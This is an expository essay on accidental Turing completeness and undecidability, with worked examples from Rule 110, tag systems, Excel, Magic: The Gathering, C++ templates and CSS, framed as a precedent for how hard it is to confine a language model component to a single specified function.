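# Accidental Turing completeness and weird machines as precedents for unplanned capability in AI components

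## Universal computation and what it means to specify a function

Some systems built for a narrow job, such as spreadsheets and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. Computer scientists call such systems Turing-complete, after the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing completeness is accidental when the builders had another purpose in mind and the system achieves it while following its own rules. Security researchers study a related phenomenon, the weird machine, which is an unplanned computer that arises when software keeps processing input after entering a state its developer never intended. In both cases, people can get a system to do something its designers did not intend or foresee. This matters in artificial intelligence because engineers often want to confine a very flexible component, such as a language model,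 to one job. The theory of Turing completeness dates from the 1930s and needs little mathematics.

### Finite-state machines and Turing machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin moves it from locked to unlocked, and a push moves it back. A finite-state machine's only memory is its current state. No such machine can check that every opening bracket has a closing partner in texts of arbitrary length, because the number of unclosed brackets can exceed the machine's number of states.

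Turing described a machine without this limit in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The machine still has finitely many states, but it also has an endless paper tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol or nothing. It scans one square at a time. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, its rule table lists what to write on the square, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

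The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a small example that adds two numbers. The number *n* appears on the tape as a block of *n* + 1 ones, so the sum 3 + 4 starts out as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the first one, moves right to the zero between the blocks, and changes it to a one. Then it returns to the left end and erases another one. Eight ones remain, which stand for 7. The rule table specifies only moves and marks. The result counts as a sum because of an encoding, a translation between blocks of ones and numbers that was fixed beforehand. Every claim about what a system computes depends on an encoding.

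An adding machine can only add, but Turing went on to design a single machine that can do the work of all the others. He first found a way to write any machine's rule table as a string of letters. The universal machine starts with such a string on its tape and keeps a running record of the described machine's tape contents, state and scanner position. To advance the record by one step, it searches the description for the rule that matches the latest entry, then copies out a new entry with that rule's changes made. Its own rule table never changes. Whoever writes the tape decides whether it adds, sorts or plays chess, so knowing all of the machine's rules isn't enough to tell what job it will do.

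The American logician Alonzo Church independently defined computation in a way that looked very different from Turing's, but the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Most computer scientists now accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can. The thesis can't be proved because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, but no one has found a counterexample.

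### Turing completeness and simulation

A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and a suitable encoding, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. To prove this, one shows that the system can simulate a machine already known to be universal. An encoder translates the machine's program and data into a starting state of the system. The system then runs without interference, and a decoder reads the answer from the result. If a card game can simulate a simple device, and that device can simulate a universal Turing machine, then the card game is universal too. Most proofs in this field use an intermediate device in this way, because some are much easier to simulate than a Turing machine.

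Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, state a condition that earlier proofs often left implicit, which is that the encoder and decoder must be simpler than the computation itself. Without that condition, almost anything would qualify. For example, one could factor a large number on a laptop, arrange pebbles to spell the answer, and claim that the pebbles did the factoring.

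No physical device has an endless tape, so strictly speaking a laptop is a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states, and nobody has ever built a Turing-complete object. By convention, people still call a real device or program Turing-complete if unlimited memory, with no other change, would make it so. The condition that nothing else changes is important. Cui, Wei and He (2026) stress in *Position*, a paper on language models, that a Turing-complete system must accept inputs of unbounded length, and that using a bigger system for each longer input does not make any one of those systems Turing-complete. The definition also ignores how much time or memory a computation takes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some functions that count as computable might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

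### Tag systems and Rule 110

Very simple systems meet the definition. Neary and Woods (2011) recount in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that the logician Emil Post invented tag systems in the 1920s and hoped to find a general method for answering questions about them, but even tiny examples behaved in extremely complicated ways. A 2-tag system works on a string of letters and has one rule for each letter. At each step, it reads the first letter, appends the string given by that letter's rule, and deletes the first two letters.

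A tag system due to Liesbeth De Mol does arithmetic with three rules: A adds CY, C adds A, and Y adds AAA. A run of As stands for a number, so AAA is 3. Starting from AAA, the string becomes ACY, YCY, YAAA and then AAAAA, which is 5. Starting from AAAA eventually gives AA. The system halves every even number and turns an odd number *x* into (3*x* + 1)/2, the process behind the "3*x* + 1 problem" in number theory. About forty years after Post invented tag systems, Marvin Minsky proved that they are universal, and John Cocke and Minsky then proved that 2-tag systems are universal too.

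A cyclic tag system is even simpler. It changes a string of 0s and 1s using a list of other such strings, which it cycles through one per step. Each step deletes the string's first symbol and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current string from the list to the end. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives an example with the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11. The string grows to 1101, then 101110, then 0111010. The next step deletes a 0, so it adds nothing and the string gets shorter.

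Matthew Cook devised cyclic tag systems as an intermediate step in his work on an even simpler system, Rule 110. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once using the same table. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
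|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110, which gives the rule its name. According to Wolfram Science's *Some Historical Notes*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram suspected by 1985 that the rule was universal, and in the 1990s he gave Cook, then a young assistant, the details to work out. Cook published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* in 2004. It relies on gliders, small patterns that travel along the row against a repeating background and change in predictable ways when they collide. Gliders in the middle of the row carry the string of a cyclic tag system. A pattern that repeats forever to the right supplies the list of strings, and another on the left sends in the other gliders the construction needs.

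*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) later gave explicit instructions for turning any Turing machine into a starting row for Rule 110. The row eventually produces the sequence 01101001101000 if and only if the Turing machine halts.

Rule 110 needs those endlessly repeating patterns on both sides, and Neary and Woods class machines that depend on such a background as only "weakly" universal. The proof's original chain of simulations was also exponentially slow, because it stored numbers as long runs of identical symbols. Neary and Woods later found a simulation that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the length of the original computation. Cotler and colleagues have since checked that the encoder and decoder also run in polynomial time.

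Wolfram concluded that the threshold of universality is probably "remarkably easy to reach", in the words of Wolfram Science. However, Neary and Woods list proofs that no Turing machine with just two states and two symbols is universal if one of its rules is for halting.

An engineer who inspects a system's parts one by one can miss that the whole is universal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) takes three cellular automaton rules that each settle into frozen or blinking patterns when used alone, and assigns them to cells in the repeating order one, two, three. With 0 written as 100 and 1 written as 000, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly. In simulations from random starting rows of 256 blocks or more, between 91 and 100 percent of runs settled into Rule 110's behaviour, but useful computation still needs a carefully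 prepared starting row.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A universal system can run any program, so questions about what it will eventually do are questions about programs in general, and some of these questions have no general method of solution. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the short proof. If some procedure always answered correctly, we could use it to write a program *q* that takes another program *p* as input and determines whether *p* would stop when given its own text. If *p* would stop, *q* goes into an endless loop; if *p* would run forever, *q* stops at once. When given its own text, *q* would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so there is no such procedure.

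Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit him with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Stephen Kleene published the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis coined the problem's name in 1958. Turing did prove that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. That result is arguably more useful than the halting problem to anyone worried about what a component might do.

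Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the idea to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. A property of the function that a program computes, such as "returns 0 when given 0", is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property.

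The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead, as slides from Harvey Mudd College explain.) Let *G* be a program that has the property. For any program *T* whose halting is in question, we can write a new program that runs *T*, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like *G*. If *T* halts, the new program computes the same function as *G* and so has the property. If *T* never halts, the new program loops forever on every input and so lacks the property. Correctly checking the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* halts, which no procedure can do for every program.

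For example, no automatic grader can grade every student program correctly, at least when submissions have no time limit, as a University of Illinois course explains.

Rice's theorem concerns what programs compute, so it doesn't prevent anyone from counting a machine's states. Limits on memory can also make a property decidable. Another University of Illinois lecture lists "uses at most 32 tape cells on blank input" among the decidable properties. A machine confined to 32 cells has only finitely many configurations, so an observer can run it until it stops, leaves those cells or repeats a configuration. The theorem also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Useful checkers exist, but as the University of Bristol's notes on *Rice's theorem* explain, they sometimes miss errors and sometimes report errors that are not there. How far these results apply to AI systems is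 a separate question, since those systems are finite and their developers can choose what to build.

### What a component does and what it must never do

A specified function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, with its limits, that a component is supposed to carry out, and nothing beyond it. Engineers can test the mapping one input at a time. If a sorting routine is supposed to return the items of a list in order, each passed test settles the matter for that list. But "nothing beyond it" is a claim about every input and every step of every run, so one bad run refutes it and no number of good runs can prove it. Turing's printing problem, the problem of whether a machine will ever print a particular symbol, has the same asymmetry. If the machine is going to print the symbol, someone who watches long enough will see it happen, but if it never will, watching alone may never settle the question.

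A full description of how a component works does not close this gap. The eight-entry table fully describes how a cell in Rule 110 behaves, yet no general method can tell from a starting row whether the sequence 01101001101000 will ever appear, because such a method would solve the halting problem. A designer could specify and build every cell correctly and still be unable to promise that the row will never produce that sequence.

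Some prohibitions are much easier to guarantee than others. A Turing machine can compute anything computable but can alter only its own tape, so we can tell without analysing its program that it will not send an email. That guarantee comes from limits on the machine's authority, meaning what it can read, change or trigger outside itself. Prohibitions are harder to guarantee when they concern actions the component has the means to take, or answers it must not give.

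### Language models as components

An ordinary program consists of instructions that somebody wrote, whereas a trained neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings were adjusted automatically using examples. A language model is a trained network that works on text. As Cui and colleagues describe the process, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes in a limited number of tokens, its context window, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. When the text outgrows the window, code around the model, called a context manager, selects which stored text to put in the window at each step. The text that a user or developer supplies is the prompt. The network stays the same from one task to the next, much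 as the universal machine's rule table does, and the prompt selects the task, such as writing a translation, a poem or a computer program. This similarity makes the older cases worth studying, although it does not prove that a language model is Turing-complete, since the model's window is finite. A company that installs a language model to answer questions about refunds wants one function but has bought a component that can carry out many others, which raises the question of whether anyone can restrict such a component to a single function.

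## Spreadsheets and card games that turned out to be computers

Turing completeness is accidental only if the builders had another purpose and the system operates within its own rules. The first condition excludes ordinary programming languages, whose designers wanted universality. It also excludes the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose inventor, John Conway, picked its rule from a large set because the behaviour looked complex enough to be interesting. The second condition excludes systems that become programmable only when they malfunction. In the video game *Pokémon Yellow*, for example, a player can write arbitrary programs for the console by walking around and buying items, but only by using a bug that corrupts the game's memory.

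These examples come from *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It also includes *Pokémon Yellow*, although the game fits better among weird machines. Gwern separates accidental cases from surprising ones. Configuration files, text editors and template languages regularly become Turing-complete by accident, often because somebody added a search-and-replace feature or a way to define abbreviations. This is so common that people who know the field stop being surprised after the first few examples.

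Games with a built-in scripting language don't surprise Gwern either, because their developers deliberately let level designers and fans program the game's behaviour. The strategy game *Age of Empires II* has such a language, but the catalogue includes the game because its villagers chase goats in a way that lets a player build NAND gates, which can be combined to make every other kind of logic gate.

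What counts as surprising varies from person to person, as Gwern says, so surprise is a poor technical category. Unsurprising cases of accidental Turing completeness matter as much as surprising ones to anyone who wants to limit a component to one job.

### Rule 110 in a spreadsheet

Rule 110, the one-row cellular automaton that Cook proved universal, fits into a spreadsheet with a single formula. Type 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 into five neighbouring cells of the top row. In each row below, a cell is 1 if the cell directly above it or that cell's right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell above and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it is 0. In Excel, the formula for cell C2 could be:

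`=IF(AND(B1=1,C1=1,D1=1),0,IF(OR(C1=1,D1=1),1,0))`

Dragging this formula across and down copies it into the other cells, and Excel adjusts the references to match. Empty cells at the edges behave like 0s. The first five rows are:

```
00001
00011
00111
01101
11111
```

Between the third row and the fourth, the fourth cell changes to 0 because it and both its neighbours were 1, and the second cell changes to 1 because its right-hand neighbour was 1. The pattern spreads to the left, so the row after 11111 needs a sixth column. The formula uses only IF, AND and OR, which an office worker might use to flag overdue invoices.

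Each row of the spreadsheet holds one step of the automaton, so a sheet with a thousand rows computes 999 steps and stops, whatever the first row contains. Because of this limit, the construction doesn't show that spreadsheets have always been universal. Microsoft Research raised the same objection to a Turing machine that the spreadsheet researcher Felienne Hermans had built from Excel formulas, because it also used a new row for each step.

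Assuming unlimited memory, as is conventional for real devices, isn't enough to make this spreadsheet Turing complete, because each extra row adds formulas as well as memory. A Turing machine can reuse old squares and its rule table never grows, whereas this spreadsheet needs a new row of formulas for every step. The person who drags the formula down the sheet supplies the repetition.

Tyszkiewicz (2013), in *The Power of Spreadsheet Computations*, handles the problem by treating a sheet of formulas as a small template that can be filled across a larger area for larger inputs. The template and the filling together can then be compared fairly with standard machine models. But any one finite sheet of this kind still runs for a fixed number of steps, so Cui and colleagues' warning about switching to ever bigger systems applies here too.

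### Excel adds recursion on purpose

Microsoft deliberately gave Excel's formulas a way to loop in December 2020. Until then, users who wanted a loop had to write a script in another language or adjust the recalculation settings to imitate one. Jones (2020), in *Announcing LAMBDA*, called the ability to loop "one of the big missing pieces in Excel formulas". The new LAMBDA function, named after a notation of Alonzo Church's, lets users define their own functions as formulas. These functions can call themselves, a technique known as recursion.

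Jones gives the example of REPLACECHARS, a function that removes unwanted characters from a text. It deletes every copy of the first unwanted character, then calls itself with the resulting text and the rest of the unwanted list, until the list is empty. Given the text "a-b\*c" and the unwanted characters "-\*", it first gets "ab\*c" with "\*" still to remove, then "abc" with nothing left to remove, and returns "abc". The number of rounds depends on the data, and they all run in one cell, so the number of rows no longer matters.

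Jones and Microsoft Research announced that LAMBDA made Excel's formula language Turing-complete, although the first release had some restrictions. The Microsoft researchers had long worked with the Excel team to turn formulas into a "full-fledged programming language". One of their early stress tests was a fixed-point combinator, a standard way to get recursion even from functions without names. Excel's Turing completeness is therefore only partly accidental. Its designers included conditions and cell references for everyday calculation, and those happened to be enough for each step of Rule 110, but they added recursion because they wanted a programming language.

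The Microsoft researchers had expected formulas, the older part of the language, to be simple. But they found that the only precise documentation of what formulas meant was Excel's source code, so they had to write their own description. A little-known function, INDIRECT, turns text into a cell reference. For example, joining the texts "A9" and "9" produces a reference to cell A99, so a formula can compute which cell it will read.

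### A Turing machine in *Magic: The Gathering*

*Magic: The Gathering* is a more purely accidental case. Two players fight with creatures and spells, each using a deck chosen from more than 20,000 published cards. A creature has a colour, a type such as Elf, and two numbers called power and toughness, so a 3/3 creature has 3 of each. It dies if its toughness falls to 0. Some cards create tokens, creatures with no card of their own, so a small deck can produce any number of them. Many cards have triggered abilities, automatic effects of the form "whenever this happens, do that".

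*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to build a universal Turing machine from the game's cards. The machine, designed by Yurii Rogozhin, has only two states and 18 symbols, and therefore 36 rules.

The tape is a set of tokens, each representing one square. *Magic*'s rules don't track which cards are next to each other, so a token's toughness records its distance from the machine's head. The token under the head is a 2/2. Green tokens are to its left and white tokens to its right, with the nearest on each side a 3/3, the next a 4/4, and so on. A token's type represents the symbol on its square, in alphabetical order from Aetherborn for the first symbol and Basilisk for the second to Sliver for the eighteenth. For example, a green 5/5 Aetherborn means that the first symbol is on the third square to the left of the head.

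The rule table consists of copies of Rotlung Reanimator and a nearly identical creature. Rotlung Reanimator normally creates a black Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. Players can use other cards to change the creature types and colours named in its text, so one copy can instead create a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. That copy encodes the rule that Rogozhin's machine, on reading the first symbol in its first state, writes the eighteenth symbol and moves left. The new creature's type gives the symbol to write, and its colour gives the direction to move.

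Alice, the first player, reads a square by casting Infest, which reduces every creature's toughness by 2 until the end of the turn. Only the tape token under the head dies. Its death triggers the matching rule, and a new 2/2 token takes its place. Alice then casts Cleansing Beam, which would damage every creature of the new token's colour, but another card makes those creatures grow by 2 points instead. She then casts Soul Snuffers, which makes every creature 1 point smaller. One side of the tape is now one square farther from the head, and the other side is one square closer.

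| | Left neighbour | Square under the head at the start | Right neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green 3/3 Elf | 2/2 Aetherborn | white 3/3 Basilisk |
| After Infest | green 3/3 Elf | white 2/2 Sliver | white 3/3 Basilisk |
| After Cleansing Beam | green 3/3 Elf | white 4/4 Sliver | white 5/5 Basilisk |
| After Soul Snuffers | green 2/2 Elf | white 3/3 Sliver | white 4/4 Basilisk |

The Elf is now the 2/2, so the head has moved left. The table leaves out Infest's reduction, which wears off at the end of the turn. Repeated Soul Snuffers would eventually shrink the creatures that serve as machinery to nothing, so most of them have all the colours that Cleansing Beam might hit, which makes them grow faster than they shrink.

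Rogozhin's machine has two states, so Bob, the second player, controls one set of rule creatures for each. All of these creatures have phasing, which makes them leave the game at the start of one of Bob's turns and return at the start of his next. The two sets alternate, so only one is present at a time. A normal step takes four turns for each player, so the same set is present for the next reading. Rules that change the state use the near-twin, Xathrid Necromancer, which creates its token tapped (turned sideways). When that token turns upright, another card moves one of Alice's spells to the bottom of her deck. This shortens the step to three turns, so the other set is present for the next reading.

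The tape can also grow. A special token marks each end. When Infest kills a marker, one triggered ability creates a new marker one square further out, and another creates a blank symbol that dies immediately, which triggers the same rule as reading a blank square.

### Why every move is forced

Alex Churchill had published a version in 2012 that needed four players and included effects that a player "may" use. Declining one could stop the machine or make it compute something else. The 2019 version uses only mandatory effects. Alice starts each turn with one card in her hand, and a card called Wild Evocation forces her to cast it. Another card puts each spell she has used at the bottom of her deck, so the same spells come back in order. Her only land, the usual source of energy for casting spells, stays tapped, which means it can't supply any. Bob has no cards in hand and skips his draws,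 and neither player's creatures can attack.

If the machine reaches its halting rule, the new token is blue, the one colour Alice lacked. She then wins through a card called Coalition Victory, which requires a creature of every colour. If the machine never halts, the game loops endlessly, and the rules declare a draw. Therefore, no procedure can determine the result of every such game, even though neither player has a decision left to make. Churchill and colleagues also give a 60-card deck that is legal in a tournament format and could, with the right draw, set up the machine on the first turn.

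Before this construction, nobody had shown that any real game was undecidable. Churchill and colleagues report that the leading formal theory of games treated a Turing machine's unlimited memory as contrary to the nature of a game. They believe that a program could always work out the next position after a legal move in *Magic*, provided that players write numbers in binary, but they see no way to prove this without examining all of the more than 20,000 cards, and new cards could make it false.

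Biderman (2020), in *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic*, extended the construction to games in which the players still have choices. Before the machine starts, the players alternate choosing whole numbers for a fixed number of turns. A player chooses a number by strengthening an attacking creature that many times. The resulting damage moves marker tokens further along the tape, so the gaps between markers record the numbers. The machine then searches for a solution to an equation involving those numbers. If it finds one, it halts and Alice wins.

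Suppose the question is whether there is a number *a* such that, for every number *b*, the equation has a solution. Alice picks *a*, Bob picks *b*, and Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. Biderman's construction works for any number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", and longer chains give harder questions. Even an imaginary device that solved the halting problem could not answer all these questions. Together, these games make deciding who has a winning strategy at least as hard as deciding whether any given statement about whole-number arithmetic is true. Biderman conjectures that it is no harder.

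### A newer card game with a weaker result

In *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (autumn 2026), Dalaklis and Fields build a Turing machine in *Riftbound*, a card game released in 2025, again using tokens as the tape. A Mech token can be "buffed", "empowered", both or neither, which gives four symbols. The number of Sprite tokens gives the position of the head, and three other cards, each empowered or not, store the machine's state in binary. After setup, the whole computation takes place in a single turn, because the player can keep recycling cards to generate unlimited resources. The number of card plays needed to write an input of *k* symbols grows roughly with the square of *k*.

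Dalaklis and Fields acknowledge that their result is weaker than the one for *Magic* because the opponent must leave the machine alone. The player's role is at least as important a difference. Gwern treats *Magic*, PowerPoint animations and CSS (the language that styles web pages) as slightly impure cases because a person may have to keep making the only available move or click, though doing so adds no logic. In *Riftbound*, however, the player looks up each step in the Turing machine's rule table and then chooses the cards that carry it out.

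Dalaklis and Fields show that *Riftbound* gives a player unlimited storage that can be rewritten within a turn, and that no procedure can always determine whether following a given strategy will win. They exclude strategies in which a player runs a whole computation outside the game and then concedes or plays on according to the answer. Even so, a person who follows a rule table while making marks on paper is also a Turing machine, and nobody would say the paper does the computing, so their construction doesn't show that the game runs a program by itself.

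### C++ templates

The C++ language is universal by design, but its compiler, the program that translates C++ code into a form a computer can run, became programmable by accident. C++ templates are definitions with blanks for the compiler to fill in. For example, a programmer can define a list once, with blanks for its length and the type of item it holds, and then ask for a list of four whole numbers. According to Veldhuizen, in *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation*, the designers meant templates for this kind of reuse but unintentionally gave programmers a way to make the compiler compute.

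Erwin Unruh discovered that a compiler could be made to do calculations while compiling a program. He wrote a program that produced error messages when someone tried to compile it, and the messages contained the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which the compiler had calculated.

Veldhuizen explains the method with a simpler example, raising a number to a power. One template defines *X* to the power *Y* as *X* times *X* to the power *Y* − 1. A second template covers only the case where *Y* is 0, and gives 1. To find 5 to the power 3, the compiler also has to fill in the template for the powers 2, 1 and 0 in turn. When two templates fit, it chooses the more specific one, so at 0 it uses the second template and the chain ends. The compiler has then computed the answer, 125, before the program runs. The template that refers to itself acts as a loop, and the choice between templates acts as a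 condition.

The 3*x* + 1 process from De Mol's tag system can be written just as easily using C++ templates. Veldhuizen uses it to show that there is no general way to tell whether a compiler will ever finish filling in templates. Compilers therefore stop at an arbitrary depth. Templates still count as Turing-complete if resource limits are ignored, a convention that the online catalogue *accidentally turing complete* applies to all its entries. Another catalogue, *Unexpectedly Turing-complete*, lists a tiny subset of C++ that is enough for Turing completeness, consisting of little more than templates, their special cases and ways to name types.

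Programmers soon found the accident useful. Libraries for scientific computing used templates to generate specialised code, and Veldhuizen reports that some of their routines were faster than those supplied by hardware makers. The notation was awkward because, according to Veldhuizen, nobody had designed it for this purpose.

### What these systems have in common

All of these systems have some way to store information, change it according to conditions, repeat the process, and obtain more storage as it goes on. In some cases a person does one of these things.

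| System | Stored state | Conditional change | Repetition | Growing storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spreadsheet formulas | values in cells | IF formulas | a user copies formulas into new rows | more rows and columns |
| Excel with LAMBDA | values passed to a function | IF formulas | a function calls itself | longer texts and deeper chains of calls |
| *Magic* | types, colours and toughness of tokens | triggered abilities | the same spells return in order | new tokens |
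| *Riftbound* | status of tokens and other cards | the player consults a rule table | the player recycles cards | new tokens |
| C++ templates | values and types in the blanks | the compiler picks the most specific template | a template refers to itself | templates nested inside templates |

Storage is much more powerful when a system can return to what it wrote earlier. Langton's ant is a marker that moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Christopher Langton argued that moving patterns which never meet their own earlier marks have only a limited number of states as memory. Patterns that do meet them could be Turing machines, because the grid then serves as a tape.

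Useful products contain these ingredients for ordinary reasons. A budget's total has to update when an entry changes, so cells depend on other cells. Card designers want creatures to react to events and spells to create new creatures. Library authors want to write a definition once and reuse it in others. A designer who reviews these features one at a time may never ask what they can do together.

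Gwern's warning signs of accidental Turing completeness include Boolean logic (operations such as AND and OR), any kind of search and replace, and cells or pixels that change according to their neighbours. Another is an operation whose running time is hard to predict, which may mean that the data controls what it does. Replacement rules often cause trouble because one replacement can trigger another. An automatic testing tool once sent roff, a document formatter whose first version was then 43 years old, into an endless loop by abusing its text substitution rules.

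Gwern concludes that it is difficult to write a useful system that is *not* Turing-complete. A catalogue of systems that turned out to be Turing-complete can't establish how common they are, but Rule 110 makes the claim more plausible. According to Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110*, people used to assume that universality needed complicated rules because the familiar examples were computers and programming languages. Rule 110 is universal, yet it is one of only 256 cellular automaton rules of the simplest kind.

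Small restrictions can also greatly reduce what a system can compute. The image format JPEG XL has compression features that can run Rule 110 from a 50-byte file, but it apparently divides images into squares no more than 1,024 pixels wide, which severely limits the computation. Similarly, statements about whole numbers can describe any computation if they use both addition and multiplication, but not if they use addition alone.

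Experts can take years to establish that a system is universal, even when they suspect it, and a product team with a release date is unlikely to investigate as thoroughly. Proving that Langton's ant is universal took 14 years. In 1991, Wolfram set out to confirm his suspicion that Rule 110 is universal. According to MathWorld, Cook found the main elements of the proof in 1994, and the details and corrections took several more years. For *Magic*, seven years passed between Churchill's four-player machine and the version that leaves players no choices.

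## What a proof of Turing completeness shows and what it leaves out

A proof of Turing completeness shows that a system can carry out any computation under certain conditions. Someone may have to repeatedly trigger the system's next step or prepare its starting state with great care. The computation may be extremely slow, and its result may affect nothing outside the system. Assessing a claim that a game or a file format "is a computer" therefore requires knowing what supplies the repetition, how much of the computation the encoding does, what resources the computation needs, and what the result can affect.

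### Who supplies the repetition?

In 2017 Tom Wildenhain, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a Turing machine out of PowerPoint animations. He presented it at an April 1 conference for joke research (Digital Trends, *How Super Mario, Magic*). The machine consists of ordinary shapes, hyperlinks and click-triggered animations (Saros and Qwhex, *Beyond Esolangs*, 2018). It has 1,600 animations and 700 shapes (Crotty, *Forget about AI, Here Comes PowerPoint*, 2024). The user writes a program by filling in a punch card on the slide, and then has to keep clicking whichever button is active.

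One way to test whether the person who clicks does any of the computing is to imagine replacing them with a device that knows nothing about the computation. If clicks on dead buttons do nothing, the device could click every place where a button might be, in a fixed order. The person's clicks then only supply timing, like the steady electrical pulse that a laptop's processor depends on. No such device could replace the player in *Riftbound*, because the player looks up each move in a rule table.

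*PPSuite* (2019), a hackathon project to run C programs on Wildenhain's PowerPoint machine, is a harder case. A script did the clicking, which is harmless, but a Python program also decoded each instruction and called the right operations in order. The PowerPoint tape was too short to serve as memory, so Python handled reading and writing memory too. The team said that all the meaningful computation happened in PowerPoint. That is generous to PowerPoint, because choosing the next operation is a large part of what a processor does.

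The same argument has gone on longer about CSS, the language that styles web pages. According to Jonas's *Duty calls*, browser engineers once rejected a proposed CSS feature partly because they didn't want CSS to become Turing-complete. In 2011 Eli Fox-Epstein nevertheless showed Rule 110 running on a 10-by-10 grid of checkboxes. The user repeated a fixed series of keystrokes and clicks, and the stylesheet hid the boxes that had to stay empty so that the keystrokes skipped them.

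Many websites cited this as a proof, although Fox-Epstein apparently never claimed it was one. Jonas eventually accepted the keystrokes, reasoning that a machine with a crank could perform them. The real flaw was instead in the stylesheet, where each rule found the relevant cells in the row above by counting back a fixed number of elements, so a wider grid needed longer rules. The spreadsheet version of Rule 110 has a similar problem because it needs new formulas for every step.

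In *CSS3 proven to be turing complete*, Eli and Jonas repaired the construction by using links to track which cell to update next. One fixed stylesheet then works for any width, as long as someone keeps extending the page. They describe the result as "more" Turing-complete than C. Any implementation of C fixes the length of its memory addresses, so it can use only a limited amount of memory, however much is installed.

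Clement Cherlin then removed the need to click. In *CSS is Turing Complete*, online by 2025, the user moves the mouse to a marked spot during the first five seconds and leaves it there. Parts of the page slide back and forth under the cursor, and the browser reacts as if the user had pointed at each one. The sample program, a two-state, two-symbol Turing machine, writes four 1s and halts.

Cherlin dismisses the earlier attempts because, if that much human involvement were allowed, a desert full of rocks would count as Turing-complete too. That is too harsh on the better attempts, which only need a person to repeat a fixed series of clicks without knowing the rules, whereas a person moving rocks has to follow them. As 11011110 (2026) noted on Mastodon, Cherlin's own machine seems to be limited by a tape of fixed size, which makes it decidable whether the machine halts.

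In February 2026 Lyra Rebane published a processor written in CSS that needs no user input. It runs machine code for the 8086, the Intel chip from which most desktop processors descend. Rebane explains in *x86CSS* that a CSS animation serves as the clock. The page also contains a script that can supply a faster and steadier clock, but the processor still runs with scripts turned off. It works only in browsers based on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, because it relies on recent additions to CSS such as "if" statements and custom functions.

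The demonstration settles the argument about clicking, but as a proof of Turing completeness it is no stronger than Cherlin's. Rebane implemented most of the 8086's instructions, and the default memory is 1.5 kilobytes. The memory could be made larger, but an 8086 can address only about a million bytes. Rebane did show that CSS can run ordinary compiled software, which is probably of more practical interest.

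### Does the encoding do the work?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object carries out every finite-state computation. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. An observer could watch a rock for four seconds and label its physical condition A in the first second, B in the second, A in the third and B in the fourth. Under this encoding, the rock has run the program. No condition needs two labels, because the rock's surroundings keep disturbing it and it is never in exactly the same condition twice. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

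John Searle made a similar argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that a large enough wall contains a pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. Both philosophers were attacking the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, since that view explains very little if walls run every program.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a computation is more than one sequence of states. A turnstile's table specifies what happens after a push and what would have happened after a coin. An object carries out the table only if it would have behaved correctly in both cases, and Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did.

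Chalmers saw that this requirement is too weak by itself. The rock could meet it for any program that takes no input if it had a clock and a dial that can be set to any starting state. Someone could calculate in advance which state the program would reach from each start after each tick, and label each combination of dial setting and clock reading with that state. The labels would be correct for every possible start, even though the object only ticks. Chalmers therefore also required matching internal structure. The state of the computation has to divide into parts, such as the squares of a tape. Each part has to correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts have to affect one another as the computation's parts do.

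The *Magic* machine passes because each token stands for one square, and a different token under the head would have triggered a different rule. The rock fails, and whoever labels it must also know beforehand what the program does, so the labelling contains the whole computation. Cotler and colleagues' condition on encoders rules out such a labelling, as it ruled out the pebbles that spelled an answer.

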